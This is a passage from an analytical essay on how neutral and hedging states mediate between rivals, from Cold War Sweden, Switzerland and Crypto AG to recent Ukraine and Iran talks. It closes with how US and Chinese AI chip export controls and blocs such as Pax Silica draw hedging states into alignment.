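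A partial mediator would also have less leverage if the side it favored were its own patron. When a large power mediates for a client government, it can threaten to cut off aid if the client rejects a reasonable deal. Norway or Japan could not do that to the United States, because they depend on it for protection. Of the advantages that Svensson attributes to biased mediators, this dependence would probably most weaken the ability to get their own side to accept a deal. An ally might still know its patron's intentions unusually well, which is the advantage in Kydd's model.

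Selection into mediation also works differently in civil conflicts than in conflicts between states. Melin and Svensson found that a third party's relationship with the disputants affects offers of mediation more in civil conflicts. They also found that parties to civil conflicts accept mediation only in the most costly ones, while states do not follow this pattern. A correction for selection that works for civil wars could therefore mislead when applied to great-power disputes.

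Most of these studies count a signed agreement or an end to fighting as success. They therefore leave out much of what neutral states did in the Cold War, such as the drafting of the Helsinki Final Act or the Swedish-led seismic trials, because the superpowers were not at war with each other.

Checking compliance is closer to arbitration than to mediation, since a tester delivers a finding that one party may not like. Gent and Shannon (2011) extended the study of bias from mediation to other forms of third-party help. A government can reject a biased mediator's proposal with few consequences, but if it has promised in advance to accept a laboratory's result, it has much more reason to care who runs the laboratory. Evidence that biased mediators bring more civil wars to a settlement therefore gives little support to letting one rival's ally verify the other's conduct.

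## Neutral states that took sides, secretly and openly

Sweden and Switzerland had secret ties to the West for much of the Cold War while their public policies stayed the same. Their records help separate a state's real commitments from its reputation, which statistical studies of mediation rarely do. If the Soviet Union used these states because it believed they were impartial, it should have stopped when it learned of the ties. The ties should have mattered much less if it used the two states because they were convenient, or because it preferred a neutral Sweden to one in NATO.

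### Sweden's plans for a Western rescue

By the late 1940s Swedish commanders had concluded that they could not hold off a Soviet attack for long without Western help. The Commission on Neutrality Policy's *Had there been a war* (1994), the report of an official inquiry with access to top-secret files, describes their preparations. About thirty officers had wartime liaison duties at Swedish embassies abroad or with foreign officers at Swedish headquarters. Sweden had radio links to Denmark and Norway that could have been connected to NATO's European network. From the early 1960s a secure telex line joined the defence staff to the US Air Force in West Germany. A few runways near the east coast were longer than Swedish aircraft needed, most plausibly so that damaged Western bombers could land on their way back from the Soviet Union.

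The commission found no joint war plans and no formal Western promise to defend Sweden. It argued that the preparations complied with international law because they did not oblige Sweden to fight on anyone's side. But in 1959 Prime Minister Tage Erlander had told parliament that Swedish policy ruled out preparing for, or even discussing, military cooperation with members of a great-power alliance. The commission concluded that he had deliberately given a false picture.

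Intelligence cooperation probably went further. The commission did not study it in detail and found no formal peacetime agreement between the defence staff and its foreign partners. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later revealed a secret 1954 intelligence agreement between Sweden and the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to History News Network's *Cold War treaty confirms Sweden was not neutral*. The Swedish intelligence scholar Wilhelm Agrell called it an alliance relationship in peacetime. His *Sweden and the dilemmas of neutral intelligence liaison* (2006) had already described such contacts as a closed arena where Sweden could receive and return favours.

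The United States also had influence over Sweden through the military technology it supplied. According to Säkerhetspolitiska utredningen's *Sammanfattning av betänkandet "Fred och säkerhet"* (2002), the summary of a second Swedish inquiry, a technology exchange gave Sweden access to advanced American military equipment at fairly low cost. In return, the United States could in effect veto exports of any Swedish product containing American technology, such as the Viggen fighter. Swedish governments still denounced the Vietnam War, and military cooperation seems to have grown even while diplomatic relations were at their worst.

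### What Moscow knew about Sweden

In 1963, Swedish police arrested Stig Wennerström, an air force officer who had served as an attaché in Moscow and then Washington. He confessed to spying for the Soviet Union for fifteen years. Los Angeles Times' *Stig Wennerstrom, 99; Swedish Officer Spied for Soviets During Cold War* reports that he told the Soviets about Sweden's military contacts with the United States. The Soviet government had therefore probably heard about these contacts before April 1962, when it accepted a test ban memorandum that Sweden had helped to draft.

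Soviet files contain similar evidence. Säkerhetspolitiska utredningen's *Hotet från öst* (2002), a chapter of the second inquiry, cites a May 1970 letter in which a Soviet deputy defence minister complained that Sweden had broad, one-sided military contacts with the West. He also thought that resuming Soviet-Swedish military visits would improve relations, and the Soviet defence minister went to Sweden that December.

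It is even harder to believe that Moscow saw Sweden as impartial in 1983. In April a Swedish commission accused the Soviet Union of sending submarines into Swedish waters, and relations froze. In June, according to Finnish press reports, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told Finland's president that he was worried that Swedish neutrality leaned towards the West. But in September the Soviet delegation in Madrid approved the document that placed the European disarmament conference in Stockholm.

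The second inquiry offers a reason. Moscow was cynical and suspicious about Swedish neutrality just after the war, but viewed it more favourably under Khrushchev, when it began to see some value in Sweden at least staying out of NATO. A neutral Sweden might also serve as a model for other Western countries. Giving Sweden conferences to host and drafts to write made its neutral position more attractive, regardless of what its air force was preparing to do.

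In 1988 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, offered to remove missile-armed submarines from the Baltic fleet. He said Sweden could coordinate the talks if it wanted to, decide who took part and count on Soviet support. Moscow wanted Sweden in the role because of its location and what it might agree to. Swedish officials were unenthusiastic. They thought regional limits aimed mainly at NATO could leave the Soviet Union dominant in the Baltic, and they wanted other countries' warships to keep access to it.

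This evidence covers hosting, chairing and drafting, whose results the Soviet delegates could judge for themselves. It does not show that they would have believed a Swede who vouched for Western intentions. The purpose of Swedish neutrality is also disputed. Dalsjö (2013), in *The hidden rationality of Sweden's policy of neutrality during the Cold War*, contrasts the traditional view that it aimed to reduce tension and keep the country out of a major war with the view that it mainly served peacetime purposes and would have collapsed once fighting began. Even if the second view is right, a conference in Stockholm did not depend on what Sweden would have done in a war.

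### Switzerland's unsigned embargo

In 1951 the United States pressed Switzerland to restrict sales of strategic goods to communist countries and threatened economic sanctions. The American negotiator, Harold Linder, rejected a Swiss offer to limit exports to "normal trade". In a July telegram, the US State Department objected that the offer would let Swiss exports in 1951 reach twice the level of 1949–50 and four times that of 1947–48, so any later "reduction" would start from an abnormal peak.

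The two sides settled on an informal understanding, the Hotz-Linder agreement, under which Switzerland cut this trade. The historian Sacha Zala told Swissinfo (2024) that Bern avoided a formal treaty to preserve its neutrality on paper. Bern also kept some distance in practice. According to the CIA's *Switzerland*, a later assessment of Swiss export controls, it would not accept an American customs attaché and refused to consult about particularly sensitive exports. It saw such consultations as equivalent to joining COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their embargo.

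Communist trade officials would have noticed when Swiss firms turned down orders, even if they never saw the agreement's terms. Yet in April 1955 the Soviet Union chose Swiss neutrality as the model for Austria, and three months later its leaders came to Geneva for a summit with the Western powers. Switzerland still had no alliance and no foreign bases, which mattered more to Moscow than buying a few machine tools. The agreement made Switzerland less even-handed without reducing its usefulness as a meeting place.

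### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, based near Zug, sold governments machines for encoding messages. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the firm, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*. They rigged the equipment so they could easily break the codes. The firm supplied about 120 countries from the end of the Second World War to the early 2000s, including Iran, India and Pakistan. The Soviet Union and China never bought from it.

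*The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates parts of a Swiss parliamentary committee's findings, notes that foreign intelligence services have an interest in operating behind a Swiss company because of the country's neutral image. In 1993, Swiss foreign intelligence learned who owned the firm, and it later used the weaknesses in the firm's devices itself, with American consent. Its chiefs kept this from the responsible ministers for years. The committee considered the cooperation legal, but held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did.

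Sweden also benefited. Since 1976 it had belonged to Maximator, a group of five European signals intelligence agencies that shared details of the weakened machines. Two of Europe's neutrals therefore at some point read messages that other governments had encoded on equipment from a neutral country.

The operation extended to at least one mediation. Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the US National Security Agency during the Tehran hostage crisis, said in 2020 that he could answer about 85 per cent of President Carter's questions about how Iran was reacting. Both Iran and Algeria, the mediator, were using Crypto machines. Algeria may have been scrupulous, but the United States, one of the parties, could probably read its private messages. Hörner and colleagues' case for impartial mediators depends on confidentiality, which insecure communications destroy even when the mediator is loyal.

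Iran became suspicious and in 1992 arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, whom it held for nine months. But it let Switzerland keep representing American interests in Tehran, both then and after the full story came out in 2020. Swissinfo found hardly any official reaction abroad to the revelations, and points out that governments would have had to admit their own negligence. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they forgave Switzerland. Iran probably kept the Swiss channel because it still needed one and could pass messages through Swiss diplomats without trusting Crypto's equipment.

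Foreign governments that bought Crypto AG's machines because they were Swiss had no good way to check them. Swiss agencies could inspect the devices they bought and influence the design, and the committee concluded that the company never sold them weak ones. But a second Swiss firm, Omnisec, did sell weakened machines to Swiss federal agencies, so even Swiss buyers could not safely rely on a supplier being Swiss.

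### India's treaty with Moscow

India took sides openly on 9 August 1971, when it signed a treaty of peace, friendship and cooperation with the Soviet Union as a crisis over East Pakistan moved towards war. Each country promised not to join an alliance against the other or help anyone fighting it. If either was attacked or threatened, they would consult at once about how to remove the danger. The treaty also recorded Soviet respect for India's nonalignment, and India remained in the Non-Aligned Movement. When India and Pakistan went to war that December, the Soviet Union vetoed UN Security Council resolutions that would have called for a ceasefire before Indian forces had won.

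India had chaired the supervisory commission in Vietnam since 1954, but the 1973 peace agreement replaced it with a body made up of Canada, Hungary, Indonesia and Poland. India's 1971 treaty with the Soviet Union is only one possible reason it was left out. South Vietnam was angry that India had opened a full embassy in Hanoi in 1972, and the old commission had achieved little for years. India could still join appeals to both superpowers, including the Six Nation Initiative of the 1980s.

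Pakistan, meanwhile, had served as one of the most important go-betweens of the Cold War while allied with the United States. It belonged to two alliances backed by Washington and was also close to China. Its president carried messages between Nixon and Zhou Enlai, and Henry Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing from Pakistan in July 1971. Both sides trusted Pakistan to be discreet and did not need it to be neutral in the Cold War. Pakistan also had its own reasons to want them on better terms.

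### A mandate Russia refused

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and four days later Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions. An overview published in December by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2022) lists "the bulk of EU sanctions" among Switzerland's responses to the war, along with good offices and a protecting power mandate that Russia had already rejected.

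Switzerland and Ukraine had finished negotiating the protecting power mandate on 10 August. Its main purpose was to give Ukrainians in Russia access to consular services, according to Swissinfo's *Russia rejects protecting power mandate agreed by Switzerland and Ukraine*. On 11 August, Russia's foreign ministry declared that Switzerland had lost its neutral status, DW's *Moscow* (2022) reported. The ministry's spokesman said Switzerland could not act as an intermediary or a representative because it had joined "illegal Western sanctions", according to Swissinfo's *Russia says Switzerland cannot represent its interests in Ukraine*.

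Russia was selective in refusing Switzerland, so the refusal does not prove that sanctions end a neutral state's usefulness. Switzerland had represented Russia in Georgia and Georgia in Russia since 2009, and Moscow left those mandates in place. In February 2026 Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Geneva. Russia may have disliked the role it refused because Swiss diplomats would have been asking about Ukrainians in Russian custody. In that case the sanctions gave it a respectable reason to reject a role it did not want any country to fill.

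The sanctions probably had some effect. In June 2024 Switzerland held a large conference on peace in Ukraine at the Bürgenstock resort. It did not invite Russia, which had said it would not come, and China stayed away. A host that can attract only one of the warring parties can gather support for that party, but it is not providing good offices between the two.

### Finland and Sweden after joining NATO

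Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024, but both had already moved away from neutrality. Both had been in the European Union since 1995, and *Trapped in the twilight zone* (Dalsjö, 2017) describes Sweden as having gradually left the "cocoon of neutrality" after the Cold War. Comparing the years just before and after accession therefore measures only the last step away from neutrality.

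The loss of contact with Russia began before Sweden joined NATO. Moscow closed the Swedish consulate in St Petersburg in 2023 and the Finnish one a month later. Both closures followed expulsions of diplomats, which had become common across Europe after the invasion. If accession had been the main cause, Sweden would likely have kept its consulate longer than Finland did.

Sweden kept some of its old work elsewhere. It has represented American interests in North Korea since the 1990s. In September 2024, six months after Sweden joined NATO, its diplomats were the first from a Western country to return to Pyongyang after the pandemic. North Korea may have found the Swedish embassy useful enough to overlook Sweden's NATO membership, or it may not have cared about such a distant alliance.

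Finland's position changed more clearly. Helsinki hosted a summit between Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in 2018. In August 2025 the two met in Alaska, and three days later Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, joined other European leaders at the White House to support Ukraine. He had become an ally who might influence Washington, which could be more valuable to Finland than hosting, but Moscow had no reason to see him as a go-between.

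The International Criminal Court created another obstacle in March 2023 when it issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. Finland, Sweden and Switzerland belong to the court and would normally have to arrest him, while the United States, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and Qatar do not. Switzerland said in 2025 that it could grant him immunity for peace talks. Some summits would probably have moved away from Europe's old neutral capitals even if none of those countries had changed its foreign policy.

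### Choosing a chair for the OSCE

Each year one country chairs the OSCE, the successor to the European security conference. All 57 members must agree on the choice, so the record seems to show directly which countries Russia will accept. Estonia applied for 2024, and Russia blocked it. The members settled on Malta weeks before the year began. Finland, by then a NATO member, followed in 2025, and Switzerland in 2026.

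Finland's year as chair is a poor test because the members chose it in December 2021, before the invasion and before Finland applied to NATO. Russia could not later remove Finland on its own because that also required consensus. Estonia, Malta and Switzerland are better tests because Russia decided on them during the war. It refused Estonia, a NATO member, and accepted Malta and Switzerland, which are outside NATO. Malta and Switzerland both apply EU sanctions, so sanctions alone did not disqualify a chair.

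Three decisions are too few to separate NATO membership from other reasons. Estonia was one of Russia's harshest critics and shares a border with it, and Moscow might have accepted a friendlier alliance member, as it had before 2022. Even so, the choice of Malta suggests that a state outside the alliances still has some value when a post must be filled and one side refuses the obvious candidate.

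As chair of the OSCE, Malta got the members to agree on four senior officials in December 2024, including a Turkish secretary-general, but it could not restore normal business. Swissinfo reported in 2025 that Russia's ability to block decisions had left the organisation without a regular budget for three years. The chair's status could determine whether the members met, but not whether Russia wanted the meeting to achieve anything.

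### Where the work went

Türkiye took over the European neutrals' role as mediator most directly in the war in Ukraine. It belongs to NATO and sold Ukraine armed drones, but it did not join the sanctions on Russia and kept buying Russian gas. Russian and Ukrainian delegations negotiated in Istanbul in March 2022 and again in 2025, when they agreed on large prisoner exchanges. Russia thus found a NATO member more acceptable than Switzerland, which had joined no alliance. This seems to be because Türkiye still offered things Russia wanted, including trade and an open route for travel.

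Türkiye also helped inspect ships. In July 2022 it and the United Nations brokered a deal to let Ukrainian grain leave through the Black Sea. Teams of Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN inspectors checked the ships near Istanbul. These teams resembled the balanced ones that Menninga found effective in civil wars, with two outsiders added. The arrangement worked for about a year. Inspections slowed, and Ukraine accused Russia of obstruction. Russia left the deal in July 2023, and Türkiye and the UN could not keep the inspections going without it.

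The Gulf states took on much of the work of hosting talks and passing messages. In February 2025 American and Russian ministers held talks in Riyadh, and the next month Ukrainian officials met the Americans in Jeddah. Qatar helped return Ukrainian children from Russia, and the United Arab Emirates arranged many prisoner exchanges. These countries have money, working ties with Moscow and Washington, and leaders who can decide quickly. Few have the small corps of disarmament lawyers and scientists that Sweden or Switzerland built over decades.

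Of the tasks neutral mediators once did, drafting has passed to other states least successfully. The most discussed text of the war in Ukraine, a 28-point plan that became public in November 2025, came from American envoys who had consulted a Russian official. Ukraine and its European supporters objected that it favoured Moscow, and American and Ukrainian negotiators then revised it in Geneva. No neutral government produced a text that both sides used as the basis for a settlement. A great power can put more pressure on the parties than Sweden or India could, but its draft also looks more like a demand.

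In Iran's disputes with the United States, Switzerland remained the American protecting power in Tehran, but Oman did much of the mediation. In April and May 2025, Oman carried proposals between the two sides in five rounds of nuclear talks, held in Muscat and in Rome, the capital of a NATO member. Israel attacked Iran in June, two days before a planned sixth round. Iran later fired missiles at a large American air base in Qatar, and Qatar still helped to arrange a ceasefire soon afterward.

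Qatar had also held Iranian money as an intermediary, as Algeria did in 1981. In September 2023 the United States and Iran each released five prisoners, and about six billion dollars of Iranian money moved from South Korea to accounts in Doha, for humanitarian purchases only. After Hamas attacked Israel the following month, American officials said they had agreed with Qatar to withhold the money from Iran for the time being. Algeria's central bank had held a similar sum under published terms that neither side could easily change. Qatar depended on the United States for its defence, which made it a less reliable custodian from Iran's point of view.

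American and Israeli forces attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, two days after Oman had mediated another round of talks in Geneva. In April Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire and hosted American and Iranian delegations in Islamabad, but they left without an agreement. Pakistan has represented Iranian interests in Washington since the early 1990s and also has a long military relationship with the United States. It hedges between powers rather than staying neutral, and has close ties to China and Saudi Arabia. Its earlier role as a go-between for Nixon and Zhou suggests that mediation by such states is not new.

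The hosts of the 2025 trade talks between the United States and China were even more interchangeable. Delegations met in Geneva in May, London in June, Stockholm in July, Madrid in September and Kuala Lumpur in October. Three of those cities are in NATO countries, including Sweden, which had joined little more than a year earlier. Beijing often criticises NATO, but the alliance was not a party to the tariff dispute. The Geneva talks produced a 90-day truce, and Kuala Lumpur was convenient because Trump was attending a regional summit there. Hosting did little to protect Switzerland, since Washington imposed a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods in August.

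No other country appears to have taken over the consular mandate that Russia refused Switzerland, although the Red Cross, officials of the two governments and mediators handle parts of it, mostly through exchanges and individual cases. The larger loss was the monitoring of the ceasefire lines in eastern Ukraine, which an OSCE mission had carried out from 2014. Also from 2014, a series of Swiss, Austrian and Finnish diplomats convened the talks between Ukraine and Russia. The first, Heidi Tagliavini, led the negotiations that produced the fragile Minsk ceasefires, according to Swissinfo.

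The invasion ended those talks. In March 2022, before Finland and Sweden had applied to join NATO, Russia refused to extend the mission. The mission had a Turkish head and observers from both NATO and non-NATO countries, the kind of mixed staff that might replace neutral monitors elsewhere. Russia closed it because it no longer wanted anyone to observe a ceasefire, and it would probably have closed a more neutral mission too.

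## How AI blocs draw in states that hedge

Sweden's Viggen fighter contained American technology, which gave Washington a veto over its export. Governments that control the supply of AI have similar power over their customers and can use it over more decisions, including who owns a country's data centres and whom those centres serve.

### From chips to models

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, and factories in Taiwan make most of them with partly American tools. Under US law, the American government claims control over such chips even if they never enter the United States, so it can require a licence for a sale between two foreign companies. It can use the licence to limit how many chips a buyer gets and where they may go.

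The buyer installs the chips in a data centre and often rents out the computing power, so a company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing them. To prevent this, the supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are.

The last step is the model, and a company that runs one on its own servers can withdraw access at once. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended them for everyone until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, but the user still needs chips to run it.

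In July 2025 President Trump also ordered a programme to export complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for particular countries, and the US government can help with financing. A buyer gets a working system sooner than if it assembled one itself, but will probably find it harder to replace any part with a Chinese one.

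### The tiers of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to set conditions on every country's access to advanced chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have given the United States and eighteen close partners, including Finland and Sweden, almost unrestricted access. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes would have received none. Most other countries, including Switzerland, Austria, India and Singapore, would have received a national quota.

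A company in this middle group could apply for a certificate that let it buy more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed to its entire country, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). It would first have to reassess its business with embargoed countries, including China. A firm in Zurich or Singapore might have dropped Chinese customers to qualify, even if its government did not want to take sides.

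Neutrality seems to have mattered little in how the rule grouped countries. Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance, was in the favoured group, while Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle group. The rule is therefore weak evidence that Finland and Sweden got better access to chips by joining NATO.

The quotas never took effect because the Trump administration said on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce them. This let Chinese subsidiaries abroad buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026), thought they had bought them "very likely at scale". A year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance to stop the sales, but did not require data centres to switch off the chips they already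 had.

### An Emirati company under pressure to become American

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, used to work with both the United States and China. It bought equipment from Huawei and held shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. American officials feared that it would pass technology to China. In December 2023 its chief executive said that it could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware, and by February 2024 its investment arm had sold its Chinese holdings. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April and took a seat on its board, under assurances agreed with the American and UAE governments.

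In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into a more favourable export category and let Emirati government agencies buy advanced chips without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) reports that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 received the same right for 270 days. Under the official notice, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), they must apply to keep that right if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027. Eight American groups, including Microsoft and OpenAI, have approval with no such deadline.

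This is probably the clearest case so far of an AI bloc absorbing a state that hedged. Abu Dhabi gave up a balanced position in exchange for chips, and its leading AI company may now give up its nationality too. The notice also cites the UAE's part in the American campaign against Iran earlier in 2026, so the reasons were not only commercial.

G42 gave up Chinese hardware but could still build on Chinese models. In September 2025, it and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open-weight model from China's Alibaba.

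### Chips for rent in South-East Asia

Malaysia has become one of the world's fastest-growing sites for data centres, many of them serving Chinese firms. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to move American AI chips out of or through the country. According to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*, this amounted to making Malaysia an extension of American export controls. In October it signed a trade agreement with Washington that included promises to cooperate on export controls and to keep Malaysian companies from undermining them. China's commerce ministry expressed grave concerns about the deal in November.

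On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its controls on chip sales to cover chip rentals. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, or about 16,000 units, so the limit is around 750 such chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

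A data centre cannot avoid the limit by splitting capacity between linked sites. It also cannot serve a non-Chinese company that is training models for a Chinese one, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. If an operator refuses to provide information about its customers, the exporter must assume the worst.

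Under the same rule, exporting advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil requires a licence unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and files monthly reports. Officials will weigh each country's export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. They may also consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

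The headquarters exemption matters a good deal for hedging because, over time, it could shift a country's computing power to American owners without its government's agreement. Singtel, Singapore's main telecoms company, needs a licence for its chips, while an American competitor may not. An economist quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* pointed out that two companies in one building could face different rules. Much of Malaysia's computing power could shift this way, since only about 30 per cent of the data centre capacity with signed power agreements there is linked to American firms, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*.

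### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate supplies of chips, minerals, energy and computing power among friendly countries. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Finland, Sweden, India, Singapore, Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan among the members in June 2026. Switzerland and Austria are not on that list, though Austria has an indirect link through the European Union, which joined in late June after France had initially objected. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by September.

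The formal obligations are light. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE, signed a further declaration in San Francisco. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they agreed on which technologies and infrastructure need protection, promised working groups, and stressed cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies". Each country therefore keeps its own rules, and the text does not mention China. Finland and Sweden, both NATO members, did not sign, so on this occasion several hedging states went further than they did.

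Washington may want more from Pax Silica's signatories than the text requires. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter which said that signing committed countries to stay out of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target was a new Chinese-led organisation that Kazakhstan had also joined. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether it would be sent. Brookings notes that the wording was broad enough to cover joint projects among Europe, Japan and South Korea that are unrelated to China.

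Signing has not protected states much either. A day after the San Francisco ceremony, Singapore appeared on the same list of diversion risks as Indonesia, a founding member of the Chinese-led body. American officials evidently cared more about where chips ended up than which declarations a government had signed.

### China's offer

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Laos, Kazakhstan and Indonesia, met in Shanghai and signed the agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony. The organisation is to be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The signatories count as founding members,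 but such organisations usually can't do much until states ratify their founding agreements.

The next day Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, and proposed cooperation with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League and the African Union. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Huawei presented a system at the same conference that links many chips for large data centres. Such systems are the main alternative China offers governments that cannot get enough American chips or do not want to depend on them.

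Chinese open-weight models are easier to adopt because they perform close to the frontier and cost little to use. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its South-East Asian language model based on Alibaba's Qwen, after building earlier versions on American models. A government that does this depends little on Beijing, because it keeps its copy of the model whatever happens to relations. Buyers of Huawei data centres are more dependent, since they need Huawei's software, repairs and replacement chips.

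China appears to ask for less exclusivity than the United States, at least in AI. Kazakhstan could join China's organisation while belonging to Pax Silica. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked about the San Francisco declaration, objected to "exclusive groupings" but announced no penalty. China may ask for less partly because it has fewer advanced chips to withhold.

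China uses pressure where it has leverage. In May 2025 American officials warned companies around the world against using Huawei's AI chips. China's commerce ministry replied that firms that implemented the restrictions could be breaking Chinese law (Okun and Viterale, *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*). That same month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. In October China said it would require licences for foreign goods containing small amounts of its rare earths, which chipmakers need, then suspended the plan after a deal with Trump. A company that trades with both powers could at some point be unable to obey both.

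### What four states have promised

The UAE has promised Washington the most. It signed Pax Silica in January 2026, runs export controls with American officials posted there, and has accepted that private Emirati companies need individual approval before they can buy advanced chips freely. It also has a long-standing strategic partnership with China and shares a position with it in BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that also includes Russia and India. In July 2025 BRICS leaders called for AI governance centred on the United Nations, which suits Beijing but requires nothing specific of Abu Dhabi.

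Singapore signed Pax Silica at its launch but has been more careful about what it will enforce. After the November rule, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that his government could help American officials check companies in Singapore. According to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but acts against businesses that use Singapore to get around them. It also has a broad partnership with China, upgraded in 2023, and a regular dialogue with Beijing on digital policy.

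India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 and signed the San Francisco declaration. It also backed the BRICS statement, and in January 2025 its technology minister said India would host the Chinese model DeepSeek on its own servers. India hedges mainly to avoid depending on the United States. But it has a territorial dispute with China and has banned many Chinese apps since a deadly border clash in 2020, so Beijing has little reason to regard it as disinterested.

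Switzerland has made the fewest commitments in AI. In November 2025 it agreed to a trade framework under which the United States cut its tariff on Swiss goods from 39 to 15 per cent and Swiss companies promised large investments there. It has had a free trade agreement with China since 2014 and has been negotiating an update. Its public research institutions trained Apertus, an open language model released in 2025, on a national supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Switzerland therefore depends on American hardware almost as much as the others do, but it has made no comparable pledge in return.

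The UAE and Singapore have made specific promises to Washington, and American officials can refuse licences if either country breaks them. Their promises to Beijing are mostly statements of principle, though both countries have a great deal of trade with China to lose.

### Dependence and mediation

So far, states have continued to mediate after accepting a supplier's conditions, which suggests that supply dependence does not end their usefulness as go-betweens. The UAE arranged its many prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine after G42 announced its break with Chinese hardware. In October 2025, Malaysia hosted American and Chinese trade negotiators on the same weekend that it signed its agreement with Washington.

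Neither case is a very hard test. The dispute between Russia and Ukraine was not about AI chips. The Malaysian talks are more relevant, because export controls were one of the issues the two powers disagreed on. But the negotiators needed only a venue, and Beijing complained about the agreement after the talks had ended.

The Cold War record also suggests that a state can follow one side's trade restrictions and still host talks. Switzerland informally went along with the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, yet Soviet leaders still came to Geneva. Similarly, a government that depends on Nvidia can still issue visas to a Chinese delegation. Beijing may also have a reason to keep using such states, much as Moscow preferred a neutral Sweden to one in NATO.

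When a go-between carries messages, the main risk is to confidentiality. American companies run much of the cloud computing in Singapore and the Gulf, and American courts and agencies can demand data from them. After Crypto AG, a Chinese diplomat would have reason to be wary of sending anything through such a system. The go-between could reduce this risk by carrying sensitive messages by hand.

Mediators are more exposed when they draft proposals. If Washington and Beijing asked Singapore to propose limits on large data centres, it would be writing about a resource that it obtains through American licences, which officials grant case by case and partly on the basis of its cooperation. Even if the text were fair, China could reasonably wonder whether Singapore had left out anything that Washington disliked. The United States could have the same suspicion about a state that relied on Huawei.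 Neutral Sweden faced a weaker version of this problem because it could still build most of its own weapons.

Dependence also affects who gets information. Wong said that Singapore knows exactly how its data centres have deployed their advanced chips. A neutral monitor of computing power would need this kind of knowledge. Singapore currently offers checks on the chips to the United States, which supplied them, but has no equivalent arrangement with China.

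An exclusivity rule would do more damage than any of this. Kazakhstan can talk to officials in both AI groups because it belongs to both. If the State Department enforced a rule like the one in its draft letter, Kazakhstan would have to give up one set of contacts.

### Security and choice

The case for alignment starts from the fact that a ban on selling chips to China did not stop Chinese companies from using them. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer of American cloud companies and that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese firms. Meta had roughly that much capacity worldwide at the start of 2024. Renting this capacity to Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent was legal until November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on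 AI chip exports*. If advanced AI could help China's armed forces or its hackers, a hedging state that rents out chips without checking who uses them or for what is helping one side, whatever its official foreign policy.

States also gain from aligning. The UAE has had easier access to many American goods since July 2026, and even Brookings, which is wary of dependence on Washington, accepts that Pax Silica can protect members from Chinese pressure.

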